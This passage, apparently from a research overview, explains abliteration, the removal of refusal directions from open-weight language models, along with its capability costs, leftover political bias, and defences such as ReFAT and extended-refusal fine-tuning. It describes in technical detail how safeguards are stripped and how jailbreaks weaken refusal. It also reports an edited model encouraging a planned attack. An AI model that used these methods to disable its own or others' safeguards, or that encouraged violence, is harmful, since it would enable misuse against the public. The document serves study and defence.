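Several of Sokhansanj's test prompts dealt with matters that Chinese law regulates, such as social stability, and unmodified Chinese models answered these less often than unmodified Western models did. Some refusals therefore probably reflect a government's political rules more than any danger to the public.

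Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to its test prompts and graded how much the models' answers added. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. This suggests that models can provide more than a search engine would, although one such answer per model is a weak test. Most of these models still had their safeguards. The two whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of all requests.

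Hunter worries more about encouragement than about information. He describes abliterated models with a "bubbly persona" that congratulate the user on the idea of building a bomb, and he fears what this could do to someone with no other social contact. When a congressional staffer at an NCITE demonstration asked a model whether to go through with the attack it had just planned, it replied, "Yes, you should." Weidmann's analogy does not answer Hunter's concern, because a search engine would not give that reply. However, a single reply cannot show how often abliterated models encourage violence, or whether abliteration causes them to do so. Parents have also accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

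Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain, which leads sceptics to doubt that AI will transform terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* largely accepts this reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion about abliterated models, because they are cheap and simple, and no provider can monitor them or cut off access when they run on private hardware. This argument applies best to smaller models, since the article concedes that an individual could not run the largest ones at home. The article also defends publishing open weights, for reasons that include privacy, cost and national independence, and calls for refusals that are harder to remove.

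People who agree about these dangers can still disagree about whether Hugging Face should host the edited copies. The site's content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests is not necessarily designed for either. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to the technique, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

A determined criminal could run Heretic at home, which weakens the case for removing the copies. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals can strip safeguards themselves but thinks offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, which suggests a large demand for ready-made models, and five accounts supplied 60.6% of those downloads. But these figures predate Heretic, and nobody knows how many people now make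 their own models.

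## What abliteration does to capability and other behaviour

Abliteration has little effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, but mathematics and programming scores sometimes fall much further, and the edit can shift decisions unrelated to refusal. These side effects conflict with the usual promise of abliteration, which Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, summarises as removing refusal and changing nothing else.

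### Why removing one direction can affect others

The difference in means also includes irrelevant differences between the two groups of prompts and, as Young notes, part of the average harmless activation. Projecting out the estimated direction therefore removes some of this other information on every prompt, including harmless ones.

Suppose that refusal lies along (1, 0) and that a useful signal, such as whether the text mentions quantities, lies along (0, 1). If the harmless prompts happened to mention quantities more often, the difference in means might be (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), which gives r̂ = (0.95, −0.32). Now take a harmless arithmetic question with the activation (0, 2). Its component along r̂ is −0.63, and subtracting that part gives

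(0, 2) − (−0.6, 0.2) = (0.6, 1.8).

The quantity signal is 10% weaker, and the activation has gained a refusal component. The edit also removes only 90% of the refusal component from a harmful prompt's activation, which changes from (2, 0) to (0.2, 0.6).

A signal loses a share of its strength equal to the square of the cosine similarity between its direction and r̂. Reblitz-Richardson gives a similarity of 0.012 for unrelated directions, which implies a loss of about 0.014%. Most signals should therefore barely change, while the few that overlap with r̂ lose more. This would fit Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that removing the difference-in-means direction lowers TruthfulQA scores more than removing directions found by search. But later layers can amplify a small change or compensate for it, so this arithmetic cannot predict how well an edited model will perform.

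### Knowledge, common sense and mathematics

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, December 2025) is the broadest comparison of abliteration tools. It covers four tools and 16 chat models with roughly 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but it gives capability test scores from before and after abliteration for only three of the models and three of the tools.

Those models were scored on three tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K has school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The table gives each original score as a percentage, followed by the range of changes across the three tools, in percentage points.

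| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4 (−0.49 to −0.01) | 77.8 (−0.22 to +0.15) | 44.6 (−4.47 to −0.23) |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 (−0.76 to −0.28) | 83.3 (−0.16 to +0.08) | 48.5 (−0.91 to −0.15) |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 68.0 (−1.56 to −0.03) | 78.6 (−1.54 to −0.16) | 70.9 (−18.81 to +1.51) |

Knowledge and common sense barely declined. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) similarly reports that MMLU scores stayed almost flat as stronger edits cut refusal further. Mathematics was the most sensitive, but most of the evidence for this comes from one edit of Yi-1.5, which lost 18.81 points on GSM8K, more than a quarter of its original score. That loss is far outside the 95% margin of error for GSM8K scores, which is about 2.5 points either way. DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 points is probably real too, but the other seven changes could be noise.

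Mathematics might suffer most partly because errors accumulate across steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves about 85% of eight-step problems, but at 95% per step it solves only about 66%. Small errors have less opportunity to build up in a multiple-choice question.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the network. If that fully explained the loss of mathematical ability, Yi-1.5 should have got worse with every tool, but its score rose slightly with one. However, the comparison gives refusal rates for only one tool, so the edits that did less damage may also have removed less refusal. Each result also comes from a single run.

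### Older and newer models

Young's November 2026 comparison of five pairs of older and newer models also measured capability. All but 44 of its 972 harmful prompts were separate from those used to make the edits. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate on these prompts minus the older model's, in percentage points. The last column averages several direction-based edits.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After editing |
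|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |

Only the OLMo pair clearly shows greater resistance in the newer model. The two OLMo models refused about equally often before the edit, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals afterwards. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more after the edit, but it had also refused more before it, by roughly the same margin. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled. On the public test prompts, the newer Gemma kept fewer refusals than the older one.

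Chance also had a large effect on the results. When Young repeated the edits on the two smallest models, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, and once by 25. Young ran each method once on the larger models. Results varied even more for an edit that does not rely on a refusal direction, from 26 points less refusal in the newer model to 34 points more. Every rate depends on an automatic judge that nobody has checked against human labels on edited models.

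Even Olmo 3.1's resistance is limited. Young also tested a publicly shared abliterated copy, which refused only 0.7% of the harmful prompts and had an average capability score within 1 point of the original's.

Capability losses in the main experiment were mostly small. Young tested 42 edited models on knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, with two tests for programming and one for each of the others. The average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and differences of 1 or 2 points could be noise. Only two losses on a single test exceeded 8 points, both in programming (8.4 and 13.2 points). The 2025 comparison had no programming test, so its mathematics result may reflect a broader weakness in tasks that need long, exact answers.

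Young tried a more thorough version of one edit on four models, and it removed more refusal from all of them. On Gemma 4 31B, it also cut the average score by 21.4 points and the score on one of the programming tests by 53 points. These models are all ordinary releases, and abliteration may do more damage to models trained to resist it.

### Why the first word is a poor guide to damage

Abliteration tools often estimate collateral damage from the first token of the model's replies to harmless prompts. They compare the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to each possible token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

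D = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the original model's probability for token i, Q(i) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. If there were only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the edit and 0.8 and 0.2 after it, D would be about 0.04.

Young kept this divergence below a fixed cap when choosing the edits, but this did not prevent large capability losses. Across 56 modified models, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with change in capability (−0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). Divergence measured over whole answers had a stronger correlation (−0.48), with models further from the original tending to lose more capability.

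The 2025 figures for the one tool with divergence data show the same problem. Mistral 7B had the largest divergence of the three fully tested models, 0.317, but lost only 0.15 points on GSM8K. DeepSeek lost 4.47 points with a divergence of 0.043. This is not surprising, because the first token of a mathematics answer may be an opening such as "To" or "Let", and a model can get that right and still miscalculate.

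### Willingness and ability

A model that stops refusing may still fail at the task. In Young's four larger pairs, a classifier rated only about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* describes a kind of over-fitting in which removing refusal with a limited set of examples did not make a model comply with every request of the same type.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used a programming task with a checkable result to separate willingness from ability. They gave 70 secure Python programs to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and asked for versions with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. They wanted examples for training software that detects such flaws. Three automatic checkers examined each result, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the checkers flagged.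 The table gives the averages over three runs.

| Model | Programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Longer web applications | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B | Short snippets | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B | Longer web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B | Short snippets | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B | Longer web applications | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
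| 14B | Short snippets | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

After abliteration, refusals fell to 1.7% or less in every row. The largest model went from refusing every request to succeeding on nearly all of them. The smallest, the 3B model, succeeded no more often than before, because it had rarely refused to begin with. When it failed, it often copied the secure code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

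The pattern follows from arithmetic. If a model refuses a share R of the tasks and succeeds on a share A of those it attempts, its overall success rate is (1 − R) × A. An edit that removes every refusal without affecting ability raises this rate to A, a gain of R × A, which is large only if the model both refuses often and is good at the task. On the longer programs, the 7B model had succeeded in about 81% of the cases it attempted, so the edit should have brought its overall rate to about 81%, but the actual rate was 90%.

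Carleo and colleagues tested one model family and one well-known flaw, and harder attacks may need abilities that even the 14B model lacks. They also discarded any edited model that failed a quality check and tried again. More than 93% of the edited models' programs had valid syntax, but that figure covers only the models that passed the check.

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, found much less benefit on defensive security work, such as repairing vulnerable code and analysing patches. In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction raised the average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50, out of 1, while unsafe compliance with misuse requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

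The same arithmetic roughly accounts for the small gain. The original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, and the intervention lowered this to 11%. If a refusal scores zero, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted, so fewer refusals should have raised the overall score to about 0.49. Even this gain may have little to do with the refusal direction, since removing a random direction also lowered refusals to 11% and gave a score of 0.47, although it left unsafe compliance at 0.10.

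These numbers may not generalise. Each model received ten misuse requests, so unsafe compliance rose from 3 to about 14 replies out of 30. A simple rule counted a reply as unsafe if it did not refuse and contained procedural language, whether or not the procedure would work. Isaac and Gervais removed the direction at run time rather than by editing the weights. In a smaller pilot with the same three models, the security scores fell by 0.08 to 0.12.

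The result still weakens one argument for using abliterated models in security work. Fine-tuning the same models on 240 examples of authorised security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Some of that improvement may come from the models learning which kinds of answers score well. But training can also teach a model skills it lacks, which abliteration cannot do.

### Decisions on a task without refusals

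If abliteration removes only refusal, it should make no difference on a task that the original model never refuses. Fafuła tested this with weekly predictions of whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Such predictions are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two models probably reflects inclination rather than skill.

The experiment compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated copies from a single Hugging Face account. Each model received the same analyst briefs and debate transcripts for each stock, then output "up" or "down" and a confidence level. With 60 stocks, 18 weeks and five repetitions, each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, or 21,600 in total, and the original models never refused.

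The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen the difference was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). The market's rise over the period does not explain these differences, because both models in each pair received identical evidence and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The extra optimism did not improve forecasting skill, since the abliterated Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones.

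Other changes were less consistent. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both edited models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, but they were no more likely to change their answer when asked again. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data but compiled the list of doubt words afterwards, so the result on doubt is exploratory. A registered test of low confidence was uninformative because hardly any decisions fell below the chosen threshold.

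The study shows that these two abliterated copies behave differently from their originals, but it does not show that removing refusal is the cause. It had no control with a random direction removed, and the account that supplied the copies has not fully published its method. The files can also differ in other ways. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the correct template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and the clean experiment partly reversed its conclusion. Someone who downloads an edited copy may get such faults along with the edit.

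The extra optimism may also be part of a more general shift towards positive or agreeable answers, as Fafuła acknowledges, rather than something specific to finance. The stock task cannot show which is the case.

### A bias that abliteration left in place

Some users want an abliterated model because they expect it to be free of political censorship. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested that expectation with questions about Taiwan. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring uses the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) as the reference.

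The study used Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and an abliterated copy of each. The models judged pairs of opposing statements, one closer to the position of the Republic of China (ROC) and the other to that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). A pair's score is the probability of answering "yes" to the ROC statement minus the probability of answering "yes" to the PRC statement, so it runs from −1 (the PRC position) to +1 (the ROC position). Each statement appeared in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions used the same words.

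| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

For Bolt, switching between Simplified and Traditional characters had a far larger effect than abliteration. The original model gave a probability of 0.91 that Taiwan is part of the PRC when the statement was in Simplified characters, and 0.06 when it was in Traditional ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap, so a weaker grasp of Simplified Chinese does not explain the difference.

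Abliteration mostly made Bolt more likely to say "yes", even to contradictory claims. In Traditional Chinese, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and that Taiwan is part of the PRC from 0.42 to 0.60. Fafuła suggests a similar shift toward agreement to explain the stock predictions. Refusals often begin with "no", so an edit that suppresses refusal might also make "no" less likely elsewhere, but neither study tested this.

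Qwen changed more. The original refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the abliterated copy refused none. Its scores on Taiwan moved away from the PRC position, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of at least 0.77 in all three versions. It also kept using official Chinese names for the events of 1989 in its own voice.

The models in both pairs were heavily compressed, which undid about half of the edit in some of Bolt's matrices and may have hidden part of the edit's effect. In the Qwen pair, many of the edited matrices also had higher numerical precision than the originals, so the edit was not the only difference between the two models.

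The bias may persist because it comes from what the models learned and not from refusal. Ko found that, in 740,000 Chinese web documents, Simplified text about Taiwan used terms associated with the PRC's position 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. A model trained on such text could learn to associate each script with a different answer. Abliteration adds no information that would correct that association, but a prompt can. When Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence system prompt that described Taiwan as a sovereign state, its scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. The prompt supplied most of the answers, so this result shows only that the model will follow the prompt.

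## Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT)

A developer who wants refusals to survive abliteration has to prepare the weights before release. One way is refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. Yu and colleagues presented ReFAT at ICLR 2025. They designed it to protect models from jailbreak prompts and included ablation as only one of the attacks in their tests. Other researchers later evaluated ReFAT as a defence for released weights.

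### What successful jailbreak prompts have in common

ReFAT relies on the link between successful jailbreak prompts and a weaker refusal component. Arditi and colleagues had found this link for only one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. When they added the suffix to 128 harmful requests, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high.

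Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and applied four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, rewrites by a second language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. For each kind, they kept the prompts that succeeded and calculated the average shift in the activations:

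s = μ(attacked requests) − μ(original requests)

If a jailbreak prompt acts like ablation, s should point roughly opposite to the refusal direction r, so the cosine similarity between s and −r should be well above zero. It was for all four attacks in all three models, except in the earliest layers. The similarity was much lower when the researchers split their prompts into two random groups and used the difference between the groups' averages in place of r.

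The jailbreaks mostly stopped working when the researchers restored the component along r̂ to its average value for the original requests. For example, if that average was 4 and a jailbreak lowered the component to 1, they would set it back to 4 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

This shows that the jailbreaks work only when the component is low, but they may do more than lower it. A high enough component can make a model refuse almost anything, as Arditi and colleagues showed with harmless instructions. Yu and colleagues partly address this by reporting that scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, hardly changed when they fixed the component at the higher level. However, they label these scores as ablation results in their table, so it is unclear which intervention the scores reflect.

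### How general the link is

Yu and colleagues call the mechanism universal. Other studies support the link between jailbreaks and a weakened refusal direction for several kinds of attack. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that all six kinds of jailbreak prompt they tested reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also measured a marked fall in this similarity. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported that successful jailbreaks weakened a closely related harmfulness direction in most of the models tested.

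The evidence against a universal mechanism comes from studies that compared attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) covers 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes often failed on types of attack absent from their training data, which suggests that different attacks exploit different features. Those features could still all lower the refusal component, so this result does not directly contradict Yu and colleagues.

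*HARC* is harder to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' claim. In Llama-3.1 8B, prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, and requests disguised as code lowered both. Requests rewritten by a second language model lowered the harmfulness signal, but the refusal signal stayed active. Yu and colleagues had found a shift away from refusal in four attacks, including this kind of rewriting. The two results may be compatible, because the refusal signal can fall and still be well above its level on harmless prompts. The studies also used different versions of Llama.

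Zhao and colleagues found that lowering the refusal signal does not necessarily make a model represent a request as harmless. For ReFAT, it matters more how many attacks depend on a low refusal component, because training with the component removed does not simulate attacks that succeed while it is high.

### Ablation as a stand-in for the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or activations that someone has altered to make it fail. The aim is for the model to behave well even under the most damaging alteration allowed:

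max over θ of E[ min over δ in T of z(h + δ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, h is its activations on a harmful request, and δ is a change to those activations. T is the set of allowed changes, such as all vectors up to a certain length, and E is the average over requests. The safety score z is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a refusal and the probability of a compliant reply. It is about 2.2 when a refusal is nine times as likely as a compliant reply, and about −1.4 when a refusal is a quarter as likely.

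The inner part of the formula finds the change δ that most favours compliance. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model favours refusal despite that change. The inner search takes a lot of compute because it usually needs many rounds. Each round has a forward pass, which runs the text through the network, and a backward pass, which calculates how to alter δ to favour compliance more. Yu and colleagues skip the search and use ablation as the change. They calculate the refusal direction from two averages, which takes only a few extra forward passes.

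"Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training" checked that ablation is a reasonable substitute by comparing the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. For each HarmBench request that a model normally refused, it ranked all 100 by their effect on z. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging.

The comparison with 100 random vectors supports using ablation as a damaging change that takes little compute, but it is too weak a test to show that ablation approximates the worst case. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so most would barely affect refusal, and a proper search might find a much more harmful vector than any of the 100. The published formulas also don't match the description. They divide one logarithm by another instead of taking the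 logarithm of a ratio, and they add the refusal direction where the argument requires removing it.

### The training step

The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations. Yu and colleagues added 150 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, to discourage the models from refusing too broadly. Training then repeated the following procedure:

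1. Every four steps, the researchers computed a new difference in means at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts.
2. On a random half of the steps, they ablated the resulting directions while the model processed the harmful requests. They did this in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. They adjusted the weights to make refusals of the harmful requests more likely, with or without ablation.
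4. They also trained the model to give helpful answers to harmless requests, always without ablation.

The quantity to minimise is

L = −p E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction ablated)] − (1 − p) E[log P(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log P(answer | harmless request)]

where p is the probability of ablation, which the researchers set to 0.5. The first term penalises the model for failing to refuse when the usual signal is missing, so training has to strengthen some other route to refusal. The second term preserves refusal under normal conditions, and the third penalises the model for refusing everything. Nothing is ablated once training ends, and the finished model runs like any other.

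In both their analysis and the ablation attack, Yu and colleagues set the component along r̂ to its average on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero had harmed performance. That average is well away from zero in Llama-3 8B, so zeroing could also leave the model refusing. The average is closer to zero in Gemma 2B, one of the models Arditi and colleagues studied, which may explain why they reported no such loss of performance.

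The researchers left the harmless average out of training because calculating it slowed the process and brought little benefit. It may also be unnecessary because their pseudocode subtracts the whole difference between the harmful and harmless averages instead of projecting out the direction. Suppose the component along the refusal direction averages 4 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. Projecting out the direction gives 0, and adding back the harmless average gives 1. Subtracting the difference of 3 takes a typical harmful prompt from 4 to 1 in one step. But a prompt that starts at 6 would still have a component of 3, so this subtraction is milder than ablation for requests that activate refusal strongly.

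### Results against prompts and ablation

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, averaged over three judge models.

| Model | No attack | Optimised suffix | Rewritten by a model | Genetic algorithm | Human-written | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
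| Llama-3 8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

After ReFAT, every attack succeeded less often on every model. For Llama-3 8B, ablation succeeded on 53.3% of requests before training and 10.4% afterwards, 2.8 points more than with no attack. For Mistral and Gemma, ablation still succeeded on about a fifth of requests.

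Some of this improvement could come from the extra refusal examples alone, so the researchers also trained each model on the same data without ablation, a control they call refusal training. They also compared ReFAT with three other kinds of adversarial training: R2D2, which trains on optimised jailbreak prompts; continuous adversarial training (CAT), which alters the vectors that represent the input tokens; and latent adversarial training (LAT), which alters the residual stream. The next table shows the attack success rate under ablation and the number of forward and backward passes each method needs.

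| Training | Forward / backward passes | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 1 / 1 | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 / 6 | 43.9 | 44.6 | not tested |
| CAT | 11 / 11 | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| LAT | 11 / 11 | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 1.5 / 1 | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

On Llama-3 8B, refusal training barely helped, so almost all the protection against ablation came from ReFAT's use of ablation in training. On Gemma, refusal training alone achieved about two thirds of the reduction. ReFAT did much better than the other methods against ablation, as expected, since only ReFAT trained on it. Its lead against jailbreak prompts was less consistent. On Llama-3 8B, LAT did better than ReFAT against optimised suffixes (9.1% vs 13.3%) but worse against rewritten prompts (20.7% vs 11.5%).

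ReFAT also required far less compute than the other forms of adversarial training. Yu and colleagues put its compute at about 1/1,700 of R2D2's, but that ratio counts only forward passes. If forward and backward passes are counted equally, ReFAT used about 1/1,000 as much compute as R2D2, and CAT and LAT each used about nine times as much as ReFAT.

The models' general ability hardly changed. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points for Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 for Gemma, while MT-Bench scores fell by 0.26 points or less. On 100 XSTest requests held out from training, compliance rose from 97.2% to 97.6% for Llama, and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% for Gemma. Refusal training alone lowered Mistral's compliance by the same amount, so ablation probably did not cause the drop. These figures may understate over-refusal because the models were trained on similar XSTest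 requests. But the models refused at most 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which should prompt a refusal.

### Whether the protection depends on the direction used in training

Brugere and colleagues raise the main objection to ReFAT, arguing that an attacker can estimate a new direction by using different prompts, a different layer or a different token position. Coalson and Hong argue that ReFAT strengthens an existing refusal mechanism instead of creating independent ones, so they remove several directions during training.

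For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations that average (3, 0) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones, so the refusal direction is (1, 0). A developer trains the model with that direction removed, and it learns a second signal, which changes the average on harmful prompts to (3, 2). Removing (1, 0) now leaves (0, 2), so the model can still refuse. But an attacker who measures the difference in means again will get (3, 2), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0).

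ReFAT partly addresses this objection by recomputing the direction every four steps. In the example, the second signal would soon become part of the direction being removed, and the model would then need a signal that doesn't appear in a difference between averages. If the second entry were 2 for half of the harmful prompts and −2 for the other half, its average would be zero, and ablation would leave it in place.

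However, the recomputed directions may be unreliable. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing in a similar defence and found the directions very unstable. They struggled to find ones that reliably caused refusal when added and prevented it when removed, so they used a fixed direction instead. If the same happened in ReFAT, some training steps removed a vector that had little to do with refusal. Yu and colleagues do not report testing how adding or removing the recomputed directions affected refusal.

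The ablation results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Yu and colleagues do not say whether they re-estimated the refusal direction after training. Someone abliterating a released model would measure the direction in that model. If the test used the original model's direction instead, it does not show much about how well ReFAT resists abliteration.

Yu and colleagues' attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. It succeeded on 53.3% of requests to the original Llama-3 8B, whereas Arditi and colleagues' classifier rated 85% of the same model's replies as unsafe after ablation. The two figures are not directly comparable because the requests and judges differed. But Arditi and colleagues tested candidate directions from many layers and positions and chose the most effective, and Yu and colleagues do not report doing this.

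The jailbreak results are better evidence that the protection extends beyond one direction. The attacks succeeded less often after ReFAT, even though they do not use an estimate of the refusal direction and the models were not trained on them. However, these results cover only attacks made through prompts, and someone who can edit the weights has more options.

Sample replies suggest that the original direction still influenced how the model began its reply, but that something else produced the refusal. Under ablation, the ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B often began in the same cheerful tone as the unprotected model, then declined or explained why the request was harmful.

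The remaining failures suggest that ReFAT's protection also depends on the prompts used to compute the refusal direction. Several optimised suffixes that still worked led the model to answer in a language other than English or in very colloquial English, unlike the harmless prompts used. Yu and colleagues recommend using more varied prompts. They tested only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Brugere and colleagues later trained eight other models with ReFAT and attacked them, five scored worse overall than the same models with no defence.

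## Fine-tuning on longer refusals

ReFAT alters a model's activations during training. Extended-refusal fine-tuning instead trains the model on longer refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) observe that most chat models decline with a brief stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They suspect that training on such similar sentences leaves a concentrated signal in the activations, which abliteration can easily find and remove. They argue that if a model learned to discuss the request, decline it and give its reasons, the signal would be more dispersed and removing one direction would have less effect.

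### The training data

The researchers collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets, including AdvBench and BeaverTails. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a three-part reply to each. If someone asked how to read a sister's diary without her noticing, for example, a reply in this style might run:

- **Neutral overview:** "A diary is a private record of someone's experiences and feelings. Some have a small lock, mostly as a sign that the contents are personal."
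- **Explicit refusal:** "I can't help you read your sister's diary without her permission."
- **Ethical reason:** "Reading it would invade her privacy and could damage her trust in you."

To keep the models helpful, the researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, for 10,000 examples in total. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number of ordinary instructions as 5,732.) They then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B for three passes through the data. The method does not compute a refusal direction during training, so any developer who can fine-tune a model can use it.

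### Refusals before and after abliteration

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested the models on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge. For every model, including the defended ones, they estimated new candidate directions at each layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. They then removed the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping coherence above 70%. The attack was therefore fitted to each model after its training, but it is unclear whether this was also true in the tests of ReFAT.

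The researchers also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity is better. The test text was 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the results before and after abliteration.

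| Model | Refusal (%) | Coherence (%) | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0 / 20.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 47.5 / 46.8 | 14.1 / 18.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, defended | 100.0 / 92.7 | 100.0 / 89.1 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 16.7 / 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 / 15.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 65.6 / 64.0 | 21.6 / 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, defended | 100.0 / 90.9 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 65.0 / 64.5 | 23.7 / 25.4 |
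| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 / 13.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.9 / 59.6 | 24.1 / 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, defended | 100.0 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 96.2 | 59.6 / 54.4 | 26.7 / 49.5 |

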